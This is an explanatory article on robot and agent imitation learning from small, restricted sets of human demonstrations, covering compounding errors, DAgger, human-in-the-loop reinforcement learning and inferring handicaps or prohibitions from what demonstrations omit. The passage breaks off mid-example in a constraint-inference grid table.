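# Learning from a few human demonstrations in restricted settings, and how far human skill can be trusted as a training signal

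## Demonstrations, restricted settings and human error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the sequence of situations the demonstrator met and the action they took in each. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for imitation learning.

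Engineers use demonstrations partly because nobody can write a rule for every situation on a road. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add that a numerical score for good behaviour is hard to design, that an optimiser may exploit its flaws, and that learning by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. Showing a robot what to do is often easier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But people give few demonstrations, tend to give them where they feel safe, and make mistakes. What an agent can learn from these demonstrations depends on what they leave out and on what a person's actions are evidence of.

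### A highway, a simulator and an ambulance

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses an example that helps explain the basic terms, a self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car's state at any moment is the description it acts on, which consists of its own lane and the position of the nearest car, truck and ambulance in each lane. Its three actions are to move left, move right or stay. After each action, the car receives a reward, a number that scores the result, with large negative values for dangerous errors. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action.

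Rewards arrive one at a time, and a good decision has to count the later ones too. The Q-value does this. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that an ambulance is coming up behind the car. Moving right loses 1 point for the delay, and ordinary driving then earns 20, so the Q-value of moving right is 19. Staying loses nothing now, but two steps later the ambulance is stuck behind the car, which brings a penalty of 50 before the same 20 points are earned. The Q-value of staying is therefore −30, which is 49 points lower than that of moving right, even though staying has the higher immediate reward.

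The agent in the example learned in a simulator by Q-learning. This method starts from rough estimates of the Q-values and corrects one of them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Gammelli and colleagues note that the estimates converge on the values of the best possible policy only if training keeps visiting every pair of state and action. The simulator had no ambulances, so the agent got a lot of practice with cars and trucks but none with the one vehicle that calls for different behaviour.

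A person can fill that gap because she recognises an ambulance and knows how to respond to it. But she is not comfortable among large trucks and vans, so she records her demonstrations on roads without them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this restricted part of reality the "demo world".

| World | Ordinary cars | Large trucks | Ambulances | Who has experience there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | yes | yes | no | the agent |
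| Demonstration world | yes | no | yes | the person |
| Real world | yes | yes | yes | neither, in full |

In the formal version, the simulator, the demonstration world and the real world share the same actions, rewards and physics, and differ only in the states they contain. This understates the simulator's flaws, since real simulators also get some of the physics wrong. The simulator and the demonstration world each contain some of the real world's states, but together they may not contain all of them. For example, neither the agent nor the person has practised driving with a truck alongside and an ambulance behind. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave aside the states where both would fail.

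A blind spot is a region of states where the agent or the person makes systematic and serious errors. The test is whether the Q-value of the best action exceeds that of the chosen action by more than a threshold ε, with both values taken under the optimal policy. Nobody knows these values for real roads, so methods for finding blind spots have to rely on indirect signs.

Whether a demonstration can correct the agent's blind spot also depends on the cause. In this formulation, the agent's sensors register ambulances, but training has taught it to disregard the signal. A demonstration can show that the signal is important. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019), an MIT News article on the same research, instead describes a car that lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car. A demonstration can't make up for missing sensors. In the 2019 experiments,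 the human driver was played by a second program, which the researchers trained by Q-learning in the demonstration world.

### Copying actions and inferring goals

Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as a supervised learning problem. Each state is an input, the demonstrator's action is the output to predict, and training adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. For a policy π that outputs probabilities, this means minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the recorded state-action pairs. The method uses no reward, which makes it simple but also means that its score measures agreement with the demonstrator rather than success at the task. According to *Physical AI*, a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control; success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy then reaches.

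The classic case is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a network trained on simulated road images. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported a version that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) gives the reasons for the change. The 1,200 synthetic scenes took about six hours of computing to generate. The resulting network could follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, but it had trouble with sharp bends when the synthetic roads curved less than the real one. So Pomerleau had a person drive the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image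 and the driver's current steering direction. Afterwards the network steered at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's maximum, including on stretches of road it had never encountered.

Using a human driver solved one problem but created another, because he kept to the middle of the road and the recordings never showed how to get back there. A network that drifted slightly would reach positions for which it had no examples, where small errors compound. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjusted the steering direction to match, which turned one image into 15 training examples. Pomerleau used geometry to calculate the steering for the shifted positions, which the driver had never been in.

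Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that an expert appears to be pursuing, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference from cloning as learning "why" an expert acts rather than "how". Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, and can fail at junctions the expert never visited. The inverse method might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies across the city. However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits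 any recording because every policy is optimal under it.

### Why demonstrations are few and cautious

Every recording takes a skilled person's time, and often a robot or a vehicle as well. *Learning from Observation* (2025), another survey, names the cost of collecting expert demonstrations in quantity as a drawback of cloning. A carmaker can log ordinary driving cheaply and in bulk, but another hour of clear motorway adds very little. *Physical AI* distinguishes diversity across environments and objects from repetition under the same conditions, and only the repetition is cheap to collect. Pomerleau had this problem on a small scale. A long straight stretch would fill the training set with near-identical images, and the network would "forget" what it had learned about bends.

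Danger further narrows the range of situations that demonstrations cover. The most informative recordings would show a skid, a near miss, or an ambulance boxed in between two trucks, but few people would stage those with a driver at the wheel. Demonstrators also choose which situations to drive in. The driver in the example sensibly avoids roads with large trucks, which keeps the quality of her recordings high but leaves out the states in which she would have driven badly. Her recordings therefore look better than her driving would on the real road.

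### Four reasons for a different action

Suppose a recording shows the driver moving from the middle lane to the left at a point where the agent would have stayed. This action mismatch does not by itself show that either of them is wrong. The agent may be at fault if an ambulance is nearby and the agent's policy ignores ambulances. If the mismatch comes from the person, there are four possible explanations.

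A demonstrator may slip. Pomerleau expected "occasional momentary incorrect steering directions" from his driver and designed the training to tolerate them. At each update, his program replaced 15 of the 200 stored scenes, the ten with the lowest error and five at random, so that bad examples could not accumulate. Such slips are unrelated to the state, so across many recordings of similar states the right action outnumbers them. With few recordings, a slip may be the only evidence for a given state.

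A demonstrator repeats a systematic mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. If the driver always brakes too hard beside a truck, a hundred recordings on truck routes would only make a cloned policy more certain to do the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that suboptimal experts can bias the data and that agents may then reproduce that bias, particularly in edge cases.

The controls may also have prevented the action the demonstrator wanted. *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) describes people who talked aloud while teaching a robot arm. One said that the gripper "can't really go down any further", and another, unable to take an object from the best side, settled for picking it up at an angle. Without the audio, that motion would look like a free choice. Similarly, the hydraulic drive in Pomerleau's van could not exceed 20 miles per hour, so its recordings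 could not show how fast a driver would have liked to go.

The last possibility is that both lanes were fine, in which case the two actions have the same Q-value and the mismatch is harmless. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that some tasks require a precise path, while others allow a different path to a similar result. Good demonstrations that differ can still mislead a crude learner. If half the demonstrators steer left around a stopped truck and half steer right, a policy that minimises squared error on the steering angle will average the two and head for the truck.

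Q-values, if available, would separate the harmless choice from the rest, but they would not distinguish a slip from a mistake or a handicap, because all three can reduce expected return by the same amount. Repetition helps distinguish a mistake from a slip, since only the mistake recurs in the same states. A handicap can recur as consistently as a mistake, so finding it requires changing the controls or asking the person.

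### Competence, correctness and intent

"She is a good driver", "she did the right thing here" and "this is what she wanted" are different claims that need different evidence, but it is easy to infer each one from the one before.

A person is competent over a range of states, and the evidence for this is their results in those states, so the driver's record on roads without trucks supports no conclusion about roads with them. An action is correct in a given state, relative to a given reward, if no other action has a higher Q-value. A competent driver can therefore slip and act incorrectly, while even a learner acts correctly by staying in lane on an empty road. The choice of reward also matters, because a skilled driver in a hurry may do very well by her own standard but badly by the one the agent's designers have in mind.

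What a person intended can be clear even when their action is wrong. One of the people teaching the robot said "Oop, bad grip", which leaves little doubt about the goal. A correct action may reveal much less about intent, because many different rewards would have produced it.

That ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the driving. If w is the vector of unknown weights and μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy, the policy's expected reward is w · μ. If the agent's μ lies within a distance ε of the expert's, and w has length at most 1, the two expected rewards differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are. The agent can therefore perform about as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without anyone learning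 the weights. This guarantee requires the list of features to include everything the expert's reward depends on. If the expert cares about ambulances and the list omits them, the agent could match the expert on every listed feature and still treat ambulances differently.

The learning methods depend in different ways on the person acting correctly. A cloned policy is only as good as the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell defined it, starts from "observed, optimal behavior", so it infers the person's intent by assuming that her actions are correct by her own reward. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reject this assumption for a helper with human characteristics. They instead use behaviour cloning to estimate what the person would do, whether or not it is right. Such a forecast can be accurate even where she drives badly, so it is useful for locating her errors. For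 roads with trucks, however, it is an extrapolation from roads without them.

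## Learning a task from a few demonstrations

A cloned policy learns from the states the demonstrator reached, but once it is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. A small error can therefore grow by leading the policy to states the demonstrator never reached. The number of demonstrations a task needs depends partly on how fast such errors grow and partly on what the learner has besides the demonstrations.

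### How errors compound

Behaviour cloning minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) only over states from the demonstrator's runs. Suppose training goes well, and the policy has only a 1% chance of error at each step in such states. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run of 100 steps contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Most of these errors do no harm on an empty road, but one may take the car, like Pomerleau's van, to a position that no recording covers. The 1% figure no longer applies there, so the next error is more likely and may take the car even further away.

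Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell turned this argument into a bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, π* is the expert's policy, and J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The T² appears because the learner has at most a Tε chance of departing from the expert during a run, and a departure can raise the cost of up to T steps.

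With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. With an error rate of 1%, it allows 100 over 100 steps, which is the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The worst case can occur, as in a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. The learner predicts each item from the one before, with a 1% error rate when it sees the correct previous item. If it always saw the correct item, it would make one mistake in 100 steps on average. When it has to rely on its own previous prediction, the expected number rises to about 29 because errors compound.

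### DAgger

If the trouble is that the learner reaches states the expert never demonstrated, one remedy is to let it reach them and then ask the expert what to do. Ross and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program stores each state with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy on all the stored pairs.
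3. The new policy performs the task, mistakes included.
4. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each state that the policy reached.
5. The program adds these pairs to the stored ones and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks each round. This prevents a poor first policy from filling the data set with states that a better policy would never visit.

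After enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the learners reached, which may be harder than the states the expert reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake only makes a car drift within its lane, u is small because a good driver can soon bring it back to the middle, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². But if a mistake can send the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

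The experiments showed the largest difference between cloning and DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to predict it from the game image. Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. At the game's five steering updates per second, those 15 rounds amount to about 50 minutes of driving.

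In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when it was right against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then provided the actions needed to get free. These policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

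In step 4 of DAgger, a human expert has to give the right steering angle for a car that is not responding to them, which is unnatural and easy to get wrong. Many later systems let the expert take the controls instead, which raises the question of when they should take over.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert at any time. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound, because the worst case includes tasks with a large u. If the algorithm knows exactly how each action changes the state, the best possible dependence on length falls from T² to T^1.5, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). For 100 steps, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000.

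### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer DAgger to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is much smaller than it had seemed. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, where the older analysis had counted wrong actions. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

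J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

J now stands for expected total reward, π̂ is the learned policy, and n is the number of demonstrations. R is the largest total reward possible in a run, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies in training. The number of steps does not appear in the formula.

For a task that either succeeds or fails (R = 1) and a million candidate policies, the formula says a learner needs about 1,400 demonstrations to be 95% sure of coming within 10 percentage points of the expert's success rate. This number is the same whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. It rises only to about 2,500 with a trillion candidates, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even with two candidates, it is about 350. The constants are loose, and this kind of guarantee cannot cover a robot that learned from 20 demonstrations, even if the robot works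 well.

Foster and colleagues' proof redefines an error as any disagreement between learner and expert during a run. Until the first disagreement, both have taken the same actions and seen the same states, so the chance of an error is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. The calculation therefore doesn't need to account for the learner's unfamiliar states, and the loss of reward is at most R times the chance of an error. The logarithmic loss keeps that chance low because it fits the probability of whole runs.

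This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each worth up to one point, and a 1% chance of containing any disagreement. The possible loss is R = 100 times 1%, or one point. If the disagreements are spread evenly, the error rate per step is about 0.01%, and T²ε is also one point. The quadratic bound describes what happens if the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same policy.

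Their result has several conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must contain the expert's own policy.
- The same parameters must serve at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the dependence on length returns. DAgger can help in that case.
- The total reward must not grow with length. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.
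- The expert must be consistent. With one who varies their actions at random, the loss generally shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

The first condition, that a matching policy exists, is the hardest to meet with a human demonstrator. The experiments guaranteed it by using neural networks as experts and giving the imitators the same architecture. As runs got longer, the loss of reward stayed flat in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, but it rose in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert. A human driver may react to a siren that the car's cameras cannot pick up, so no policy based on the camera images can match her. By one common measure of such a mismatch, the loss it causes again grows with the length of the task.

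Under these conditions, no method of questioning the expert beats cloning on every set of policies, though questions can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only has recordings must master the complicated pattern, while one using DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction after a few questions.

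### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A learner can exactly match discrete actions, such as moving left, moving right or staying, but its copy of a continuous action, such as a steering angle, will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors can compound far faster than quadratically when actions are continuous.

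A learner's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under conditions that look easy. In this setting, the expert is smooth and consistent, and small disturbances die out quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, and it must produce a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with at most some fixed random noise. In some such systems, the learner's error on execution over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

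A simplified case from the same work shows why. Suppose the car is a small distance x off its line, and by the next step the distance becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x (1.1 is an invented value), plus the learner's correction. Which of the two holds is a fixed property of the car, but the learner cannot tell which from the recordings, because the expert was never off the line. A correction of −1.1x removes the error in the first car but turns it into −2.2x in the second, while a correction of 1.1x removes it in the second but turns it into 2.2x in the first. With no correction the error grows in both, so no single smooth rule is safe for both cars.

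In this simplified case, errors grow even if the learner does nothing. In the main theorem, errors would die out if the learner did nothing, but it would then fail to imitate the expert in the states that the recordings cover. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their constructed systems, the cloned policy's performance got worse during training while its error on held-out expert data went down, and random control inputs performed better than every learned policy.

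The theorems for discrete actions remain true, but they aren't useful when actions are continuous, because they count any action that differs from the expert's as an error. A policy that is always off by a hundredth of a degree would be wrong 100% of the time. Foster and colleagues found that length had no effect in the walking task, which has continuous actions. This is compatible with the result of Simchowitz and colleagues, who proved that hard systems exist, because the simulated walker may not be one of them.

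Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two methods that roboticists already used and that can limit compounding errors. In action chunking, the policy chooses a sequence of actions and executes all of it before observing the state again. If the system is stable by itself, disturbances fade during each sequence, whereas a policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its own errors. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy specifies.

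If the system is not stable by itself, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's undisturbed runs can rule out exponential growth in errors, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding random noise to some of the expert's actions as they are carried out is enough, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The recordings then include the corrections that a clean demonstration leaves out. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but he calculated the corrections, whereas here the expert supplies them. In simulated running tasks, plain noise did about as well as DAgger or better, without repeatedly querying the expert. But adding noise to the steering would be dangerous with a human driver on a real road.

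### Twenty demonstrations and a reward

The most successful robots trained on small demonstration sets combine imitation with other methods. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns manipulation tasks from camera images on real robot arms, starting with 20 to 30 demonstrations per task.

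Before the robot starts practising, an operator steers the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These images train a classifier to detect when the task is complete, and its output serves as the reward. During practice, an operator watches and takes over with a hand-held 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or seems likely to fail, which happens often at first and less as the policy improves. The learning algorithm estimates Q-values and draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice.

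Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections from the operator worked best. Long interventions that carried the task through to success made the system overestimate the value of the states before them, which could destabilise training.

They compared the result with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human data. The table shows six of their tasks and the average they report.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with cloning | Success with HIL-SERL |
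|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into a holder | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Average reported | – | 49.7% | 100% |

The abstract gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, but training on the timing belt task took six hours. The finished policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by behavior cloning.

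The demonstrations gave the robot a starting point close enough to success for trial and error to find the reward, but it learned these tasks through practice. At ten seconds each, the length Luo and colleagues assume for a typical run, 20 to 30 demonstrations amount to three to five minutes of data, while the practice lasted hours and usually had a person on hand. Cloning had as much human data, so the difference in results comes from the reward and the practice. This is clearest in the Jenga task, where nobody can correct a whip in flight. The robot had 30 demonstrations and no corrections, and its success rate still went from 8% to 100%.

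The method also needs a setting where failure does little harm. A robot can drop a memory card dozens of times, and a low-level controller limits the force it applies. A car can't safely practise this way near real ambulances.

Work in 2026 has kept this approach and tried to make better use of the operator. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 successful demonstrations per task and adds corrections made with the same kind of mouse. Its five tasks include precision assembly and long manipulations of soft objects, and HIL-SERL is one of the baselines. Other groups use human corrections to fine-tune large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work because reinforcement learning still has to learn each task from beginning to end, including the parts that simpler methods could handle.

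### One demonstration per task

A learner can also learn from few demonstrations if its designers have built in most of the solution. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from a single demonstration each. A person recorded the demonstrations in less than 24 hours, or under a minute and a half per task. Earlier systems based on cloning averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

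The method, MT3, splits every task into two phases. In the first, the arm moves into position relative to the object, and only the final position matters. In the second, the arm manipulates the object, and the exact motion matters. MT3 stores the demonstrations rather than training a policy to predict actions in either phase. Given a new object and an instruction, it retrieves the demonstration whose description and object shape match best. It then estimates how the new object is placed relative to the one in the demonstration, moves the arm to the corresponding position, and replays the recorded motion.

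Replay works because objects of one kind usually call for similar motions. Mugs differ in size and handle shape, but the same grasp fits most of them. Once MT3 has found the right recording, it has almost nothing left to choose, so by the theory above it needs very little data. Replay is also an extreme form of action chunking, in which the policy cannot react to its own small errors.

In controlled tests, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every alternative with 50, including a single cloned policy for the whole task. This held for both the demonstrated objects and new ones. Each success rate is based on only 24 or 36 attempts, but the advantage was consistent.

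The built-in structure also limits these methods. Each task consists of one interaction with one object. The system receives the object's shape already separated from the background, and a held object must sit in the gripper as it did in the demonstration. If something slips during the replay, the recorded motion continues. The methods that split the task improved quickly up to about ten demonstrations and levelled off near 50, while the single cloned policy was still improving. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data, since it can learn structure that nobody built in.

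### Small data sets for software agents

Software agents, which use a language model to operate programs or write code, seem to need even less data. *LIMI* (2025), short for "Less is More", reports that an agent trained on 78 samples scored 57.2% on average across tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing. Agents trained on other data sets scored 40.9% with 10,000 samples, 33.7% with 7,610 and 39.2% with 260.

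These figures are good evidence that the choice of samples can matter more than their number, but weaker evidence of how much 78 samples can teach. The model could already write code and follow instructions, so the samples' contribution is the difference between 57.2% and the same model's score before this training. The data sets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison does not show that a smaller set is better in itself. The 78 samples also should not be counted as 78 human demonstrations. *LIMI* calls them "carefully curated", which describes how they were selected, not whether a person or a model produced the actions.

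*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) separates more clearly what people and the model each contributed. People recorded 312 computer sessions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then generated alternatives to the recorded actions. PC Agent-E, an agent trained on the combined data, scored 141% higher than it had before the training. It also beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10% in relative terms, on a benchmark that He and colleagues had revised themselves.

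People can often do a computer task well in several ways, such as with a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a search box, but a single recording shows only one. An agent cloned from it would learn to treat the others as errors. Adding alternative actions addresses this weakness of small data sets, but a model generates them, so they can also contain that model's mistakes.

He et al. found that an agent trained on the combined data did substantially better than one trained only on the 312 human recordings, and also better than one trained directly on Claude's output. The human recordings therefore added something that Claude could not supply, but they account for only part of the improvement.

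## What a restricted demonstration leaves out

Whether an agent should avoid everything that its demonstrator never did depends on why the demonstrator never did it.

Suppose a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry cups across a table where a bystander is resting a hand. In her recordings, the arm never moves diagonally because the joystick moves it along only one axis at a time. It never passes over the hand because she must not move it there, and it never enters the far corner because there are no cups there. These omissions look the same in the data, since each is a state or an action that never occurs.

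*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this problem for teams of robots, where a robot may not take an action because it is physically impossible or just unnecessary. In a restricted setting, a third possibility is that the action is prohibited.

A cloned policy leaves out whatever the demonstrator left out. If the demonstrator moved the arm slowly and steered it around a person's hand, the robot will also move slowly, and it will go around the hand as long as it stays close to the recorded states. How engineers interpret these omissions starts to matter when they want the robot to work faster than the demonstrator did, or to do a different task on the same table, because they then have to drop some omissions and keep others.

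### Reading absence as a handicap

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, assume that the demonstrator is competent and does as well as the controls allow. This differs from learning from people who make mistakes, because the controls may prevent even a competent person from showing the best behaviour. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, keeps the demonstrator's goal but discards her actions.

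It first trains a neural network to estimate how close each state is to the goal. If a demonstration reaches the goal after T steps, the target for the state at step t is

f(s_t) = δ^(T − t)

where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal has a value of 1, a state ten steps before it about 0.60, and a state 32 steps before it about 0.19. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, and the reward for each step is the change in proximity, f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t). Over a whole run these changes add up to the final proximity minus the initial one, whichever route the robot takes. Short routes still come out ahead because of discounting.

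The difficulty is in rewarding states the person never visited. An older proximity method, which Li and colleagues use as a baseline, trains the network's output towards zero on the states the robot reaches in practice. A robot that tries a shortcut therefore loses reward as soon as it leaves the demonstrated path. LfCD-GRIP replaces some of those zeros with estimates, but only where it has something reliable to base them on.

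To find anchors, the method runs the network several times on the same state, switching off a random part of the network each time (Monte Carlo dropout). If the outputs vary little, it treats the estimate as confident. The cut-off is the largest variance on any demonstrated state, so all demonstrated states qualify. When two confident states lie on the same practice run, the method interpolates the number of steps to the goal for the states between them.

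Suppose the person moves 16 steps along the top row of a grid and then 16 steps down the right-hand column to the goal. The robot leaves the top row eight steps before the corner, moves diagonally for eight steps, and joins the column eight steps below the corner. The person's path has 24 steps left where the robot leaves it and 8 where the robot rejoins it, so the state halfway along the diagonal counts as 16 steps from the goal and gets a proximity value of 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. Proximity now rises all the way along the shortcut, which encourages the robot to take it again.

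These estimates are poor early in training, so the method sets most of them to zero at first and gradually keeps more of them. Without this step, the robot failed to learn to pick up an object in simulation.

Li and colleagues tested LfCD-GRIP on a grid like this one, with one 32-step demonstration that used only horizontal and vertical moves. The robot could also move diagonally, which made a 24-step route possible. LfCD-GRIP averaged about 25 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32. But when they increased the initial training on the demonstration from two rounds to ten, LfCD-GRIP's average rose to 33.5 steps and its advantage disappeared.

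In a simulated maze called Maze2D, they capped the demonstrator's acceleration at a tenth of what the robot could use and collected 800 demonstrations.

| Method | Success rate | Actions beyond the demonstrator's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 12% | 69% |
| GAIfO, which imitates changes of state | 51% | 100% |
| GAIL, which imitates states and actions | 69% | 71% |
| LfCD-GRIP | 100% | 100% |

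GAIfO always exceeded the cap but still failed in about half of its runs, so exceeding the cap was not enough. LfCD-GRIP needed roughly 100 steps on average, compared with 264 for the demonstrator. The older proximity method needed 113, so most of the reduction in this maze came from using a reward that ignores the person's actions. Interpolation contributed about a tenth of it.

The test on a real arm comes closest to the example with the cups. People recorded 550 demonstrations of picking up a cube, using a game controller that moved a simulated arm along one axis at a time. Li and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on the physical arm. The cloned policy took about 100 seconds and LfCD-GRIP took 12. Li and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, but the ratio is about 8.3. The conference abstract (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives 11 seconds for LfCD-GRIP, which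 makes the ratio about nine.

The policy's input on that arm was the gripper's position, whether the gripper was open, the cube's position, and whether the gripper held the cube. It would not have included a bystander's hand. The method also needs a task with a definite end state, so it would suit carrying a cup to a shelf better than keeping a surface clean.

### Reading absence as a prohibition

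Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead takes the reward as known and infers what rule kept the demonstrator from getting more of it. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) simulate trajectories that would get a higher reward than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator did as well as the rules allowed, each of these trajectories must break a rule.

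A cheaper trajectory shows that something along it is off limits, but usually leaves several candidates. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how probable each would make the recordings. They assume that a person follows a route ξ with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward R(ξ), provided that the route obeys the set of constraints C:

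P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C still allows. Adding a prohibition removes routes from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best single prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any recorded route.

A nine-cell grid is enough to show the calculation. The arm has to get from the start to the goal and loses one point for each step. For now, it can move only horizontally or vertically, the directions the joystick allows.

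| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| start | hand | goal |
| D | E | F |

To keep the sum short, we count only routes of at most four steps that visit no cell twice. Of these seven routes, the direct one over the hand takes two steps and the other six take four. The weights are e⁻² and e⁻⁴, so before anything is off limits, the direct route has a probability of 55% and each of the others 7.5%. Suppose the person recorded three demonstrations and went through A, B and C each time.

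| Forbidden cell | Probability removed | Probability of the recorded route afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5% |
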